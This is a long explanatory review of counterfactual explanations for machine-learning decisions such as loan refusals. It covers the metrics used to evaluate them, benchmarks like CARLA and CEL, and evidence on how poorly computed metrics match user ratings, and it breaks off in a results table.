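# Counterfactual explanations: how they are evaluated and how users experience them

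## Counterfactual explanations and the metrics computed for them

A counterfactual explanation states how an input would have to differ for a machine-learning model to give another output. In the standard example, a bank's model refuses a loan to an applicant who earns £30,000, and the explanation is that the applicant would have got the loan with an income of £45,000. Such an explanation concerns one decision about one person. It mentions only the facts about the applicant on which the decision depended and does not describe how the model works internally.

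Researchers have published dozens of methods for producing counterfactual explanations since the mid-2010s. They compare these methods mostly by computed metrics, which are scores calculated from the model, the data and the explanation with no person involved. Liedeker, Ell and colleagues (2026) write in *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* that such metrics dominate evaluation, and that researchers typically introduce them without evidence of how users perceive an explanation's quality.

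### From explanation to recourse

The £30,000 example comes from Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell's *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017). At the time, lawyers disagreed about whether the General Data Protection Regulation, the European Union's main law on personal data, gave people a right to an explanation of automated decisions. Wachter and colleagues argued that it gave no binding right, but that organisations should offer counterfactuals anyway, for largely practical reasons. A modern neural network has millions of interacting parameters, which no layperson can reason about, and its owner has commercial reasons to keep them secret. A counterfactual doesn't require explaining or revealing those parameters, and it can still help a person understand why a decision was made, contest it (the income on file may be wrong), and see what to change to get a different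 result.

European law has since moved partly towards this idea. In February 2025, in a case involving the credit-assessment firm Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that it could be appropriate to tell people to what extent a change in their data would have led to a different result. The court added that merely handing over an algorithm is not a sufficiently intelligible explanation.

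Counterfactual explanations existed before Wachter and colleagues' 2017 paper. Brughmans, Leyman and Martens (2021), in *NICE*, trace the technique to SEDC, a method for text documents that Martens had developed with Foster Provost. Karimi, Barthe and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey of Algorithmic Recourse*, date SEDC to 2014. The 2017 paper contributed a general mathematical method and emphasized what recipients could do with the explanation.

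That emphasis has grown into its own field, called recourse. *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification* (Ustun, Spangher and Liu, 2018) defines recourse as a person's ability to obtain a desired outcome from a fixed model. The word now also refers to a counterfactual that a person can follow as a plan to reverse an unfavourable decision. Many counterfactuals fail as plans because they require impossible changes, such as becoming younger. Some features, such as having a doctorate, can be gained but not lost.

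Karimi and colleagues go further and distinguish counterfactual explanations from recommendations. An explanation describes a profile that the model would have approved, while a recommendation lists the actions that would produce that profile. Working out the actions requires knowing how features affect one another in the world. For example, someone who changes jobs for a higher salary also goes back to zero years with their employer. Most of the 50 or more papers in their survey address only the profile.

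### Searching for the nearest input

To produce a counterfactual, a program searches for an input that gets the desired output and lies as close as possible to the original. Write *x* for the original input, *x*′ for a candidate, *f* for the model, *y*′ for the desired output and *d* for a measure of distance between two inputs. Wachter and colleagues then solve

$$\arg\min_{x'}\;\max_{\lambda}\;\;\lambda\,\bigl(f(x')-y'\bigr)^2+d(x,x')$$

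The first term is the squared difference between the model's output for the candidate and the desired output. The second is the candidate's distance from the original. λ sets the weight of the first term relative to the second. In practice, the program starts with some value of λ, finds the *x*′ that minimizes the sum, and checks the model's output. When λ is low, the best candidate barely differs from *x*, because moving further away would increase the second term more than it would reduce the weighted first term. So the program raises λ and solves again until the output is close enough to the target.

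The calculation resembles training a neural network, except that it changes the input while keeping the model's weights fixed, instead of adjusting the weights to fixed data. The search can get stuck at a candidate that no small adjustment improves, so Wachter and colleagues run it from several random starting points and keep the best result.

Karimi and colleagues state the problem as a constrained one. For a yes-or-no decision it reads

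$$\min_{x'\in P}\; d(x,x')\quad\text{subject to}\quad f(x')=y'$$

where *P* is the set of inputs that could plausibly occur. Of all the plausible inputs that the model would approve, take the nearest.

A great deal then hangs on *d*. Wachter and colleagues showed how much with a small network that predicts law students' first-year grades from their earlier grade-point average, their score on the law school entrance exam and their race. An output of 0 means an average result. One student had a grade-point average of 2.7, an exam score of 18.3 and a prediction of −0.57, and the program had to find what would bring the prediction to 0. With *d* as the plain sum of squared differences, and race restricted to the values in the data, the answer was a grade-point average of 8.4, about double the usual American maximum, and an exam score of 20.6. Grade averages span only a few units and exam scores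 span many, so this distance made a whole point of grade average as cheap as a single exam point. The distance that Wachter and colleagues recommend instead divides each difference by the typical spread of the feature:

$$d(x,x')=\sum_{i}\frac{|x_i-x'_i|}{\mathrm{MAD}_i}$$

The median absolute deviation (MAD) is the median distance of a feature's values from their median. Under the MAD-weighted distance, the same student keeps the 2.7 and needs 34.9 on the exam. Summing absolute differences (the L1 distance) instead of squared ones also tends to concentrate the change in a few features. For the two black students in the same example, the nearest counterfactual raised the exam score and changed their race to white. Such a counterfactual is useless as recourse but rather good as grounds for contesting the model.

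This kind of search works best when a program can calculate in which direction a small change to each feature would move the output. Models built from decision trees, which are common for tabular data such as loan applications, don't allow this calculation. NICE, the algorithm of Brughmans and colleagues, instead starts from the training example nearest to the applicant among those the model correctly puts in the other class. It then copies that example's values into the applicant's record one feature at a time. The version tuned for proximity picks at each step the value that moves the model's score furthest per unit of distance, and it stops when the output flips. At worst it copies the whole example, which the model already puts in the other class, so it always returns a counterfactual.

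### The standard metrics, applied to one loan

Suppose a model rejects an applicant who earns $40,000 a year and asks to borrow $20,000. The model would approve the application if the applicant's income rose to $46,000 (plan A) or if the applicant asked for $16,000 instead (plan B). In the bank's data, incomes span $100,000 from lowest to highest, and loan amounts span $50,000.

Validity is whether the counterfactual input really changes the model's output to the desired one:

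$$\text{validity}(x')=\mathbf{1}\,[\,f(x')=y'\,]$$

The bold 1 equals 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. Both plans are valid by assumption. Researchers report the share of a method's counterfactuals that are valid. Mothilal, Sharma and Tan (2019) present DiCE, a method that returns several counterfactuals for each input, in *Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations*. They count only distinct counterfactuals, because a method could otherwise get a perfect score by repeating one valid answer.

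Sparsity is the number of features changed, out of *m* in all:

$$\text{sparsity}(x,x')=\sum_{i=1}^{m}\mathbf{1}\,[\,x_i\neq x'_i\,]$$

Plans A and B each change one feature, so each has a sparsity of 1. The usual argument for keeping this number low is that people can handle only about five to nine pieces of information at once. Brughmans and colleagues point out that the measure is coarse, since a $200 raise and a $10,000 raise each count as one change.

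Proximity is the total size of the changes. A common form, which NICE uses, divides each change by the range *R* of the feature in the data, so that dollars and years become comparable:

$$\text{proximity}(x,x')=\sum_{i=1}^{m}\frac{|x_i-x'_i|}{R_i}$$

A categorical feature such as housing type adds 1 if it changes and 0 otherwise. Plan A comes to 6,000 / 100,000 = 0.06 and plan B to 4,000 / 50,000 = 0.08.

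| | Change | Validity | Sparsity | Proximity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | income from $40,000 to $46,000 | 1 | 1 | 0.06 |
| Plan B | loan from $20,000 to $16,000 | 1 | 1 | 0.08 |

A lower value means a closer counterfactual. With validity and sparsity tied, a program that ranks by proximity offers the applicant plan A.

Which plan ranks first depends on the divisor. In plain dollars, plan B is the smaller change, at $4,000 against $6,000. If the bank removed its highest earners from the data, so that incomes spanned less than $75,000, plan A would score above 0.08 and plan B would come first, even though the model and the applicant had not changed. Published formulas use different divisors. Wachter and colleagues divide by the median absolute deviation. Dandl, Hofheinz and colleagues (2023), in *counterfactuals*, the paper on a software package of that name, use the Gower distance,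 which divides the range-based sum by the number of features. This shrinks every score by the same factor, so the order of the plans stays the same. Mothilal and colleagues reverse the sign, so a higher proximity is better in their results. Anyone comparing figures across papers has to check which formula each one uses.

Proximity and sparsity both compare the counterfactual with the applicant. Computed plausibility compares it with the training data. One standard formula is the average distance from the counterfactual to the *k* training examples nearest to it, here *z*₁ to *z*ₖ:

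$$\text{distance to data}(x')=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}d(x',z_j)$$

Liedeker and colleagues set *k* to 5, while *CountARFactuals* (2024) uses a weighted average over the neighbours. A low value means the counterfactual resembles real cases. Brughmans and colleagues give the example of advising someone to wait until age 140 for a loan, which scores badly because nobody in the data is close to that age. Plan A would score well if the bank's records held several people earning about $46,000 who asked for about $20,000 and were otherwise like the applicant.

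Staying close to the training data also has a practical benefit. A model's outputs are uncertain far from that data, and another model trained on the same records may disagree with them. An applicant who returns with the income the counterfactual specified may therefore be refused again if the bank has replaced its model. Some researchers assess plausibility in other ways, such as by estimating how dense the training data are around the counterfactual. Brughmans and colleagues call all of these measures proxies because plausibility cannot be measured directly.

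The last of the standard metrics applies to a set of counterfactuals. Diversity is the average distance between the members of each pair:

$$\text{diversity}(x'_1,\dots,x'_k)=\frac{2}{k(k-1)}\sum_{i<j}d(x'_i,x'_j)$$

Plans A and B differ by 0.06 in income and by 0.08 in loan amount, so their diversity is 0.14. A diverse set gives applicants a choice. For example, an applicant with no prospect of a raise may still be able to borrow less.

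DiCE builds this aim into its search. It looks for all *k* counterfactuals at once, minimising how far their predictions fall from the desired outcome on average and their average distance from the original, less a bonus for diversity. The bonus is the determinant of a square table containing 1/(1 + *d*) for every pair, where *d* is the distance between the two counterfactuals. It is 0 when two counterfactuals coincide and nears 1 when all of them lie far apart. For plans A and B it is 1 − (1/1.14)², or about 0.23. The September 2026 paper *Diversified and Perceptible Counterfactual Examples Leveraging Expert Knowledge* still describes the task in terms of proximity, sparsity and the distance between pairs.

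A method can rarely do well on every metric. Dandl and colleagues note that an input close to the original tends to get a similar output, so proximity conflicts with validity. Across 40 datasets, Brughmans and colleagues found that more plausible counterfactuals were less sparse or further from the original. DiCE returned more varied sets than simpler methods did, but its counterfactuals were further from the original. MOC, a method in Dandl and colleagues' package, avoids fixing the metrics' weights in advance. It returns every candidate that no other candidate beats on one metric without doing worse on another, and the user chooses among them.

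### Evaluation with and without people

Every score above is computed without anyone reading the explanation. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, call this functionally grounded evaluation and describe two other kinds that involve people.

Human-grounded evaluation has people, often laypeople, do a simplified task. They may choose the better of two explanations, predict the model's output from an explanation and an input, or say what would have to change for the model to give another output. Application-grounded evaluation has people do the real task or something close to it. For example, doctors make diagnoses with the system's help, or students use a homework-hint system and then take a test. Doshi-Velez and Kim want such trials to include a demanding baseline, which is how well people do with explanations written by other people.

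For the refused loan, the functionally grounded evaluation is the arithmetic that produced 0.06 and 0.08. A human-grounded evaluation might show both plans to online volunteers and ask which they would rather follow, or have them predict the model's decision on a third application. An application-grounded evaluation would give the plans to people the bank had refused and count how many got the loan when they reapplied. This would directly measure whether recourse helps people get the loan, but such a trial is slow and expensive, and a bank would have to agree to it.

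Doshi-Velez and Kim think evaluation without people is suitable for methods that are not yet mature, for cases where an experiment on people would be unethical, and above all for measures that earlier experiments with people have validated. A researcher who reports that a new method gives sparser explanations is assuming that someone has already shown that sparsity is desirable.

Mothilal and colleagues tried to approximate a user's understanding without recruiting participants. They built a simple classifier from only the original input and its counterfactuals, which gives any new case the label of whichever of these is nearest. This classifier stands in for a person who extrapolates sensibly from a few examples. They drew 1,000 random points around the original at each of three radii and checked how often the classifier agreed with the real model. With ten counterfactuals or fewer, it did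 about as well as LIME, an established explanation method that fits a linear approximation to 5,000 samples. The result gives some indication of how much information the counterfactuals carry, but not of whether people would extract it, and Mothilal and colleagues write that their metrics cannot replace behavioural experiments.

### Benchmarks: CARLA and CEL

Researchers usually argue for a new method by showing that it outperforms older ones on shared datasets, and several software libraries exist to keep the comparison fair. In *CARLA*, an early and widely adopted library from 2021, Pawelczyk, Bielawski and colleagues ran 11 methods on three datasets, covering census incomes, consumer credit and criminal reoffending. For each dataset, they explained a logistic regression and a neural network. Besides the number and size of the changes, they recorded how often a method succeeded, how long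 it took, whether it altered features that should stay fixed, how many of its changes were unnecessary, and whether the cases around a counterfactual also had the desired output.

No method did best in every comparison. On the census data with the neural network, a random search called Growing Spheres always found a working counterfactual and took a hundredth of a second, but it made nearly four unnecessary changes on average. AR-LIME, an adaptation of Ustun, Spangher and Liu's method, made no unnecessary changes but found a working counterfactual for only 28% of people.

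*CEL* (Furman, Lenkiewicz and colleagues, July 2026) is a larger benchmark. Furman and colleagues object that studies in the field use different data splits, models and definitions of the same metric, so an apparent advance may only reflect the set-up. CEL standardizes all three for 14 methods and 18 datasets. In 13 of the datasets the model assigns a class, such as good or bad credit risk, and in five it predicts a number. Ten of the methods explain individual decisions, two search for a single rule or direction of change for a whole population, and two search for rules for subgroups. Furman and colleagues trained and tested everything five times on different portions of each dataset, with two kinds of model for each type of task.

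CEL's metrics are similar to the ones above. Validity is the success rate, and sparsity is the fraction of features changed instead of the number. Proximity is the Euclidean distance, plus a count of changed categorical features where the data contain them. Plausibility is measured with a separate generative model, which estimates how dense the training data are around each counterfactual. The benchmark also reports running time, but not diversity.

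Most of the methods for individual decisions reached perfect validity, so they differed mainly on other metrics. CADEX found the closest counterfactuals, though they tended to lie in regions with little data. DiCE changed the fewest features, but its counterfactuals tended to lie in such regions too. PPCEF and CCHVAE, which both use a generative model to keep the search near realistic inputs, scored high on plausibility. CCHVAE took 11.7 seconds on average, while CEGP, the slowest method, took 474. Methods that seek one answer for everybody found it harder to produce valid counterfactuals. AReS, which looks for a single fixed change, did so for only 17% of cases in the census data, while GLANCE, which works by subgroup, came near the validity of the individual methods.

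Furman and colleagues conclude that no method dominates and that the needs of the application should guide the choice. This is sensible advice, but someone must still decide how much extra distance, or how many extra seconds, to accept for a more plausible counterfactual. The benchmark gives no basis for that decision because it did not involve people receiving explanations. Furman and colleagues list user-centred trade-offs among the directions for future work.

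## Why a computed metric may miss what a user experiences

A computed metric takes at most four things into account: the original input *x*, the counterfactual *x*′ (or a set of them), the model *f* and the training data *D*. Some metrics also consult a second model, but researchers train that model on the same data. Every such score therefore has the form

$$s=M(x,x',f,D)$$

This formula represents the person receiving the explanation only by *x*, the record the model used, so anything missing from that record does not affect the score.

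### Two applicants with the same record

Suppose Ana and Ben both have exactly the same record as the refused applicant in the loan example, and both want the $20,000 for a van. Plan A is again to earn $46,000 instead of $40,000, and plan B is to borrow only $16,000. Ana's employer offers overtime, but she needs a van that costs the full $20,000. Ben spends his evenings caring for his father, but a cheaper van would do. So Ana can follow only plan A, and Ben can follow only plan B.

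Plan A has the better proximity score for both applicants, so a program that ranks by proximity offers it to both, even though it is no use to Ben. A distance measure that ranked plan B first would fail Ana instead. Adding more metrics doesn't help, because a weighted sum of seven metrics, or a neural network trained on all seven, still starts from the same numbers for Ana and Ben and so gives them the same result. Liedeker and colleagues tested combinations of metrics against the ratings of 167 people, and they call the mismatch between metrics and perception structural.

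The size of the unavoidable error depends on how much people disagree. Say Ana rates plan A's feasibility at 5 out of 5 and Ben rates it at 1. The best single prediction is 3, which is wrong by two points for each of them. More generally, the variance of people's ratings *R* splits into two parts:

$$\operatorname{Var}(R)=\operatorname{Var}\bigl(\mathbb{E}[R\mid x,x',f,D]\bigr)+\mathbb{E}\bigl[\operatorname{Var}(R\mid x,x',f,D)\bigr]$$

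The first part is how much the average rating differs between explanations, and a perfect metric could account for all of it. The second part is how much people disagree about the same explanation of the same record. No metric of this form can account for any of that disagreement, which makes up all the variance in Ana and Ben's case.

People with identical records may also want different things from an explanation. In *Explanation Hacking*, Sullivan and Kasirzadeh (2024) imagine a 65-year-old who is refused a bank loan mainly because of age. Being five to ten years younger would have changed the decision, and so would having $50,000 less debt and $20,000 more income. The age counterfactual is closer, and from it the applicant learns why the bank refused and may have grounds for a complaint, but the applicant can't change their age. They may be able to change their debt and income, but that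 counterfactual conceals the feature that mattered most. Which is better depends on whether the applicant wants to understand the decision, challenge it or get the loan.

Computed metrics may still predict what users experience on average. Averaging over many people removes most of the disagreement between individuals, and if most people find small changes easier than large ones, proximity could predict average ratings well. Only experiments can show whether it does. A developer who must pick one method for a million applicants has good reason to care about the average, even though it is a poor guide to Ben's experience. The argument is also weaker when records are more detailed. If the bank recorded caring duties, a metric could include them.

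### From a feature to an action

Distance can be a poor measure of effort even for a single applicant. Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019) point out in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* that a change in a feature is different from the action that brings it about. To raise their income to $46,000, an applicant can look for another job, ask for a raise or work longer hours, and each of these takes a different amount of time and effort.

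In one example, an applicant could get credit with either $5,000 more income or six more months in the same job. If earning the raise would take six months of gruelling work, the applicant might as well wait. If the applicant needs the money now and can move to a better-paid job at once, an explanation that names income may be more useful. The distance between the applicant's original input and the counterfactual is the same in both situations, so a metric based only on that distance would miss the difference.

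An applicant who reaches the planned income by changing jobs may be refused again, because the move resets their length of employment. If they wait for a raise instead, their length of employment grows, and they may need a smaller raise than planned. Applicants can't learn about either effect from an explanation that covers only income, and they may not know that length of employment counted.

Barocas and colleagues also object to the divisors that make dollars comparable with years. Each lender derives them from its own data, so two lenders could give the same person different advice, and neither lender's divisors reflect how hard it is for anyone to wait a year or get a raise. How hard a change is also depends on the rest of a person's life. Advice to stay in a job, for example, would be especially hard to follow for someone hoping to move to one with better health insurance.

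These constructed examples show that distance can fail to match effort, but not how often it does. A causal model, which describes how features affect one another, could solve some of the problems without involving users. For example, it could predict how a job change would affect length of employment. But it couldn't predict how hard Ben would find it to earn another $6,000, so someone would have to ask him.

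### Asking the applicant

Budde, Majumdar and colleagues (2026), in *From Universal to Individualized Actionability*, put the user into the search itself. In the notation used for the nearest-input problem, with *A* for a set of actions and *u* for the user, their version reads

$$\min_{A}\;\mathrm{cost}_u(A;x)\quad\text{subject to}\quad f(x')=y',\;\;A\in F_u,\;\;x'\in P$$

Here *x*′ is the profile that results from the actions, including their knock-on effects. *F*ᵤ contains only the actions that this user can carry out, and costᵤ weights each change by how hard this user finds it. A lender would fill in these terms by asking applicants beforehand which features they cannot change and how hard they find it to change the rest. For Ben, *F*ᵤ excludes changes to income, so the search returns plan B.

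Budde and colleagues then tested how such restrictions affect the results, using loan data simulated from a causal model. An exhaustive search found a valid and plausible plan for 96% of people when they could change all four changeable features (income, savings, loan amount and loan duration). The share fell to 54% when each person could change only two features, picked at random, and to 22% with one feature. The average size of the changes, computed over the people who still had a valid plan, rose only from 0.057 to 0.077. A researcher who looked at that average alone would hardly notice that most applicants no longer had a plan. The restrictions were drawn at random, not taken from real people, so the experiment doesn't show how many features applicants can actually change.

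In simulations, *Personalized Algorithmic Recourse with Preference Elicitation* (2022) found that a program needed to ask each user only a handful of questions to produce plans that were easier to carry out and more often valid than those from methods that ignore the user.

Barocas and colleagues worry that a lender may need to know about an applicant's health, family and future plans to give advice that fits, even though a lender, unlike a lawyer, has no duty to act in the applicant's interest. The lender could instead offer several plans and let the applicant choose. Ana would take plan A, Ben would take plan B, and neither would have to explain why. But an outsider who saw enough plans could reconstruct the model, which lenders prefer to keep secret. A set of plans can also score high on diversity and still contain nothing that Ben can do.

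### Scoring a method on what it minimises

Many methods search for the counterfactual with the smallest distance from the original input, and researchers then evaluate the methods by distance. A good score shows that the search worked, but it is not independent evidence that the explanation is good.

The pattern appears in *RecourseBench*, a benchmark of 27 methods by Ahmed, Khotanlou and colleagues (2026). It reports results for 22 of them on a credit-default dataset with a linear model. Wachter and colleagues' method, which minimises distance, produced the counterfactuals closest to the applicants, at an average distance of 0.128. CFVAE, which uses a generative model to keep its output realistic, produced the ones nearest to the training data but furthest from the applicants, at 2.137. Each method came first on the quantity closest to its own aim, and the benchmark provides no reason to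 prefer one quantity to the other.

Such a test still has some value, because a method can score poorly on the property it was designed to achieve. C-CHVAE also aims for realistic counterfactuals and did well on plausibility in Furman and colleagues' benchmark, but here it ranked 20th of 22 for closeness to the training data. The two benchmarks use different formulas and datasets, so how plausible a method's counterfactuals appear may depend on which formula and datasets a researcher picks.

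Researchers have found the same problem with other kinds of explanation. *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics* (2022) compares methods that rate how important each feature was to a prediction. Occlusion, one of these methods, ranked first on two metrics "as expected", because its procedure already produces the best possible result on both. A random explanation ranked first on another metric, which exposed a flaw in that metric.

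Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being useful once people optimise for it. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) applies this to explanations that highlight the words that mattered to a language model. The benchmark scores these explanations by removing words and observing the model's confidence. The researchers wrapped the model in a simple program that treated the cut-down texts differently from ordinary ones. The scores went up, but the predictions and explanations on the test set stayed exactly the same, so anyone reading those explanations would have noticed no improvement.

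### How rarely researchers have asked users

Experiments with people could show which metrics are worth optimizing. *If Only We Had Better Counterfactual Explanations* (Keane, Kenny and colleagues, 2021) surveyed 100 counterfactual methods and found few such experiments. Its headline figure is that researchers had tested 21% of the methods on users, but the 25 papers it counts as doing so are 21% of all 117 papers in the review and 25% of the 100 that proposed a method. Only seven of the 100 compared one method with another in a user study. Most of the remaining studies compared counterfactuals with no explanation, which can show that counterfactuals help but not that one metric is better than another.

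Keane and colleagues list this neglect of users as the first of five deficits. The second is that researchers define plausibility by intuition. A house with 2.312 rooms is very close to a house with two, but makes no sense to a buyer. In another of their examples, a synthetic counterfactual for a brain recording was about ten times closer to the original than a real recording from the dataset, but it contained an unnatural spike.

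Researchers agree that explanations should be sparse, meaning that they change few features, but the papers that specify a number give anything from one or two up to 30. Keane and colleagues cite experiments from the University of Ulm in which people rated explanations with two or three changes well above those with one. If that holds generally, a metric that always rewards fewer changes will favor one-change explanations over the ones people prefer. Only 22% of the methods had any reported figures on coverage, which is how reliably a method gives good explanations across a representative range of cases. Only 40 of the 100 method papers reported any comparison with an alternative, even a computed one, and some of those compared only variants of their own algorithm.

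The survey is now five years old, but later work still relies on it. *Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities* (2025) repeats the 21% and calls user studies "surprisingly scarce". *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (2025) gives a newer count, but it covers every kind of explanation, so its figure isn't comparable with Keane and colleagues'. It searched titles and abstracts for terms such as "user evaluation" and examined 237 of the matching papers. About 54% of those contained an evaluation with people, which comes to 0.7% of the explainable AI literature. The true share is probably higher, since a paper can include a user study without mentioning it in the abstract.

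The existing studies vary in quality. In *Counterfactual Explanations for Misclassified Images*, Delaney, Pakrashi and colleagues (2022) criticize small samples, unbalanced materials and missing or unsuitable statistics. Keane co-wrote the paper, so this is not an independent second opinion.

The shortage is partly because recourse barely exists outside research. According to *Fairness in Algorithmic Recourse Through the Lens of Substantive Equality of Opportunity* (2024), there are no public datasets of real recourse, and even the bank that tells a refused applicant what to change seems to exist only in the literature. The nearest real equivalent is the list of reason codes that American lenders use. Code 24, for example, means that the applicant has too many bank cards with a high balance compared to the credit limit, but it doesn't specify how many is too many. Recourse is also hard to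 simulate in a laboratory, because participants would have to feel that a machine had treated them unfairly in something that mattered to them.

All this leaves the metrics untested, which is different from showing that they are wrong.

### What computed metrics do well

Keane and colleagues would keep computed metrics. They call distance a "rough, but reasonable, proxy" for a method's overall performance, and propose a standard set of measures that experiments with people would calibrate.

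The answers to some questions also don't depend on the user. Whether the model would approve an income of $46,000 has the same answer for Ana and for Ben, so a validity score can treat them alike. Asking them wouldn't help, since neither can see inside the model. In Ahmed and colleagues' benchmark, a method called LARR found a working counterfactual for every case in data on criminal reoffending when the model was linear, but for none when it was a neural network. With the same change of model, CFVAE's success rate on that data dropped from 100% to 38%. A person reading a failed plan could easily find it clear, sensible and achievable, and would discover the problem only when they reapplied.

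A survey of applicants also would not reveal whether a plan will still work after the model changes. Ahmed and colleagues produced counterfactuals for a neural network trained on one set of German credit data, then checked them against a network trained on another. The validity of counterfactuals from APAS, a method meant to withstand such changes, fell from 0.92 to 0.42.

Human ratings are also hard to collect at the scale of a benchmark. The benchmark covers roughly 200 combinations of method, model and dataset, with up to 50 refused cases in each, or up to 10,000 counterfactuals in total. Liedeker and colleagues recruited 167 people to rate 85 counterfactuals. At that rate, rating all 10,000 would take almost 20,000 people, and revising a method would mean recruiting again. A computer can repeat the whole evaluation under the same conditions, so it makes sense to use metrics to rule out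 methods that don't work before recruiting anyone.

The case for proximity, sparsity and computed plausibility is weaker when researchers use them to draw conclusions about people. For example, Ahmed and colleagues write that having to change all seven features in the reoffending data would be "cognitively overwhelming". They may well be right, but they base this claim on the number of features.

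## Seven metrics compared with the ratings of 167 people

In March 2026, Liedeker and colleagues calculated seven metrics for 85 counterfactuals, had 167 people rate the same counterfactuals, and found only weak and inconsistent relationships between the metrics and the ratings. They conclude that there is a "structural gap" between how researchers evaluate counterfactuals and how users experience them. Their results are good evidence that none of the seven metrics is a close substitute for asking people. However, the sample is too small to show that the metrics contain no information about people's opinions, and the data don't support calling the gap "structural".

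Earlier benchmarks had mostly compared metrics with each other. In *M4* (2023), Li, Du and colleagues studied explanations that score how much each part of an image, or each word of a text, mattered to a model's prediction. These explanations should be faithful, meaning they reflect what the model does. Nobody knows the true importance of each part, so researchers measure faithfulness indirectly. One metric is how far the model's confidence falls when the parts the explanation ranks highest are hidden. Another is how similar the explanation is to the average explanation across several models.

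Li and colleagues compared five such metrics and found correlations ranging from −0.59 to 0.58, with three of the ten pairs close to zero. (A correlation of 1 or −1 means a perfect straight-line relationship, and 0 means none.) The two metrics with the −0.59 correlation broadly agree, because one of them gives low scores to good explanations. *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* (2024), a larger benchmark of 17 methods and 20 metrics, also found a high risk that conflicting metrics make rankings unreliable.

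Metrics that disagree can't all be close proxies for the same thing, but researchers can't tell from the disagreement which to trust. Two completely uncorrelated metrics could even each have a correlation of 0.71 with people's ratings, if they captured different things that people care about. Li and colleagues combine their five metrics with equal weights, but finding out whether people would weight them equally requires collecting ratings.

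### The explanations and the questions

Liedeker and colleagues used three public datasets. One describes edible and poisonous mushrooms, one sorts people into seven obesity levels by their eating habits and physical condition, and one records whether patients have heart disease. For each dataset, they trained a model made of many decision trees on 80% of the records, then searched for counterfactuals for the remaining 20%. They used one search method, Counterfactuals Guided by Prototypes, which looks for an input close to both the original and typical examples of the desired class. It found valid counterfactuals for fewer than half of the records in each dataset.

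| Dataset | Features | Records tried | Valid counterfactuals | Counterfactuals rated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mushrooms | 22 | 1,625 | 755 | 30 |
| Obesity | 16 | 423 | 211 | 30 |
| Heart disease | 13 | 60 | 25 | 25 |

Participants saw only valid counterfactuals, so the experiment doesn't test validity as a metric. Liedeker and colleagues grouped the mushroom and obesity counterfactuals by similarity of their scores on the seven metrics and chose some from every group. They used all 25 heart disease counterfactuals.

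The 167 participants came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each person rated 12 counterfactuals, four from each dataset. A table showed each counterfactual beside the original record, with the changed features highlighted. Participants answered five questions about each one, on whether the model's prediction was accurate and whether the explanation was understandable, plausible, sufficiently detailed and satisfying. Answers ran from 1 ("definitely yes") to 4 ("definitely no"), and "I don't know" was also an option. This produced 2,004 sets of five answers, or about 24 sets per counterfactual.

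For each counterfactual, Liedeker and colleagues averaged the answers to each question, then averaged the five results into a combined quality score. This was reasonable because the answers were similar across questions, with a single underlying dimension accounting for 74% of their variance. But participants may have formed one general impression and reported it five times. The question about accuracy concerns the model's prediction rather than the explanation, and few people can tell from a table whether a mushroom is poisonous.

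None of the participants received an explanation of a decision about themselves. They could judge whether it made sense that a mushroom with a different smell would be edible, but they had nothing of their own to change or gain. The questionnaire also leaves out perceived feasibility, which is rated in CounterEval, the dataset used in *Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities*. Ana and Ben would probably have given similar answers here, because they disagreed about what each of them could do.

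### Four more metrics

Three of the seven metrics are sparsity, proximity and closeness, which is Liedeker and colleagues' term for the average distance to the five nearest training examples. A counterfactual that changes both the refused loan applicant's income and the loan amount can illustrate the other four.

Diversity normally describes how much several counterfactuals differ from each other. Liedeker and colleagues instead calculate it within one counterfactual, as the average unrelatedness of the features that changed. With *S* for the set of all pairs of changed features,

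$$\text{diversity within } x'=\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{\{i,j\}\in S}\bigl(1-\mathrm{NMI}(i,j)\bigr)$$

NMI is normalized mutual information, which is 0 if you can learn nothing about one feature from the other and 1 if you can determine it exactly. If income and loan amount have an NMI of 0.2, the diversity is 0.8. Diversity is undefined for a counterfactual that changes only one feature, because there are no pairs to compare.

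The oracle score measures whether a second model agrees that the counterfactual belongs to the desired class *c*. It multiplies the two models' probabilities:

$$\text{oracle score}(x')=\hat P_1(c\mid x')\cdot \hat P_2(c\mid x')$$

If the bank's model gives the changed application a 90% chance of approval and the second model gives it 60%, the score is 0.54. A high score suggests that the approval doesn't depend on a quirk of one model.

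The trust score compares distances to training examples. Write *d*_pred for the average distance from the counterfactual to the three nearest examples of the class the model predicts for it, and *d*_other for the same average for the nearest other class:

$$\text{trust score}(x')=\frac{d_{\text{other}}}{d_{\text{pred}}}$$

If the changed application lies 0.05 from the nearest approved applicants and 0.10 from the nearest refused ones, its trust score is 2. The name comes from research on when to trust a model's prediction, and the score does not measure whether people trust the explanation.

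Completeness is the share of the model's most important features that the counterfactual changes. Liedeker and colleagues estimate importance with SHAP, a common method that divides a prediction into a contribution φ from each feature. With *C* for the set of changed features and *T* for the five features that contributed most to the original decision,

$$\text{completeness}(x,x')=\frac{\sum_{i\in C\cap T}|\phi_i|}{\sum_{i\in T}|\phi_i|}$$

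Suppose the top five contributions are 0.30 for income, 0.20 for loan amount, and 0.20, 0.20 and 0.10 for three features that stay the same. Completeness is then 0.50 / 1.00 = 0.5. Changing another feature never lowers completeness, but it always makes sparsity worse. A developer therefore can't choose between a short explanation and a complete one without knowing which people prefer.

### Which metrics went with better or worse ratings

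Across all 85 counterfactuals, only the trust score correlated significantly with the combined quality score. The other six correlations were between −0.1 and 0.1. The results were different when Liedeker and colleagues analyzed each dataset separately.

| Counterfactuals | Metrics with notable correlations | Correlation with ratings |
|---|---|---|
| All 85 | trust score | 0.307 |
| Mushrooms | sparsity, proximity, closeness, diversity | −0.38 to −0.64 |
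| Obesity | diversity, trust score, completeness | 0.37 to 0.52 |
| Heart disease | none | weak, in both directions |

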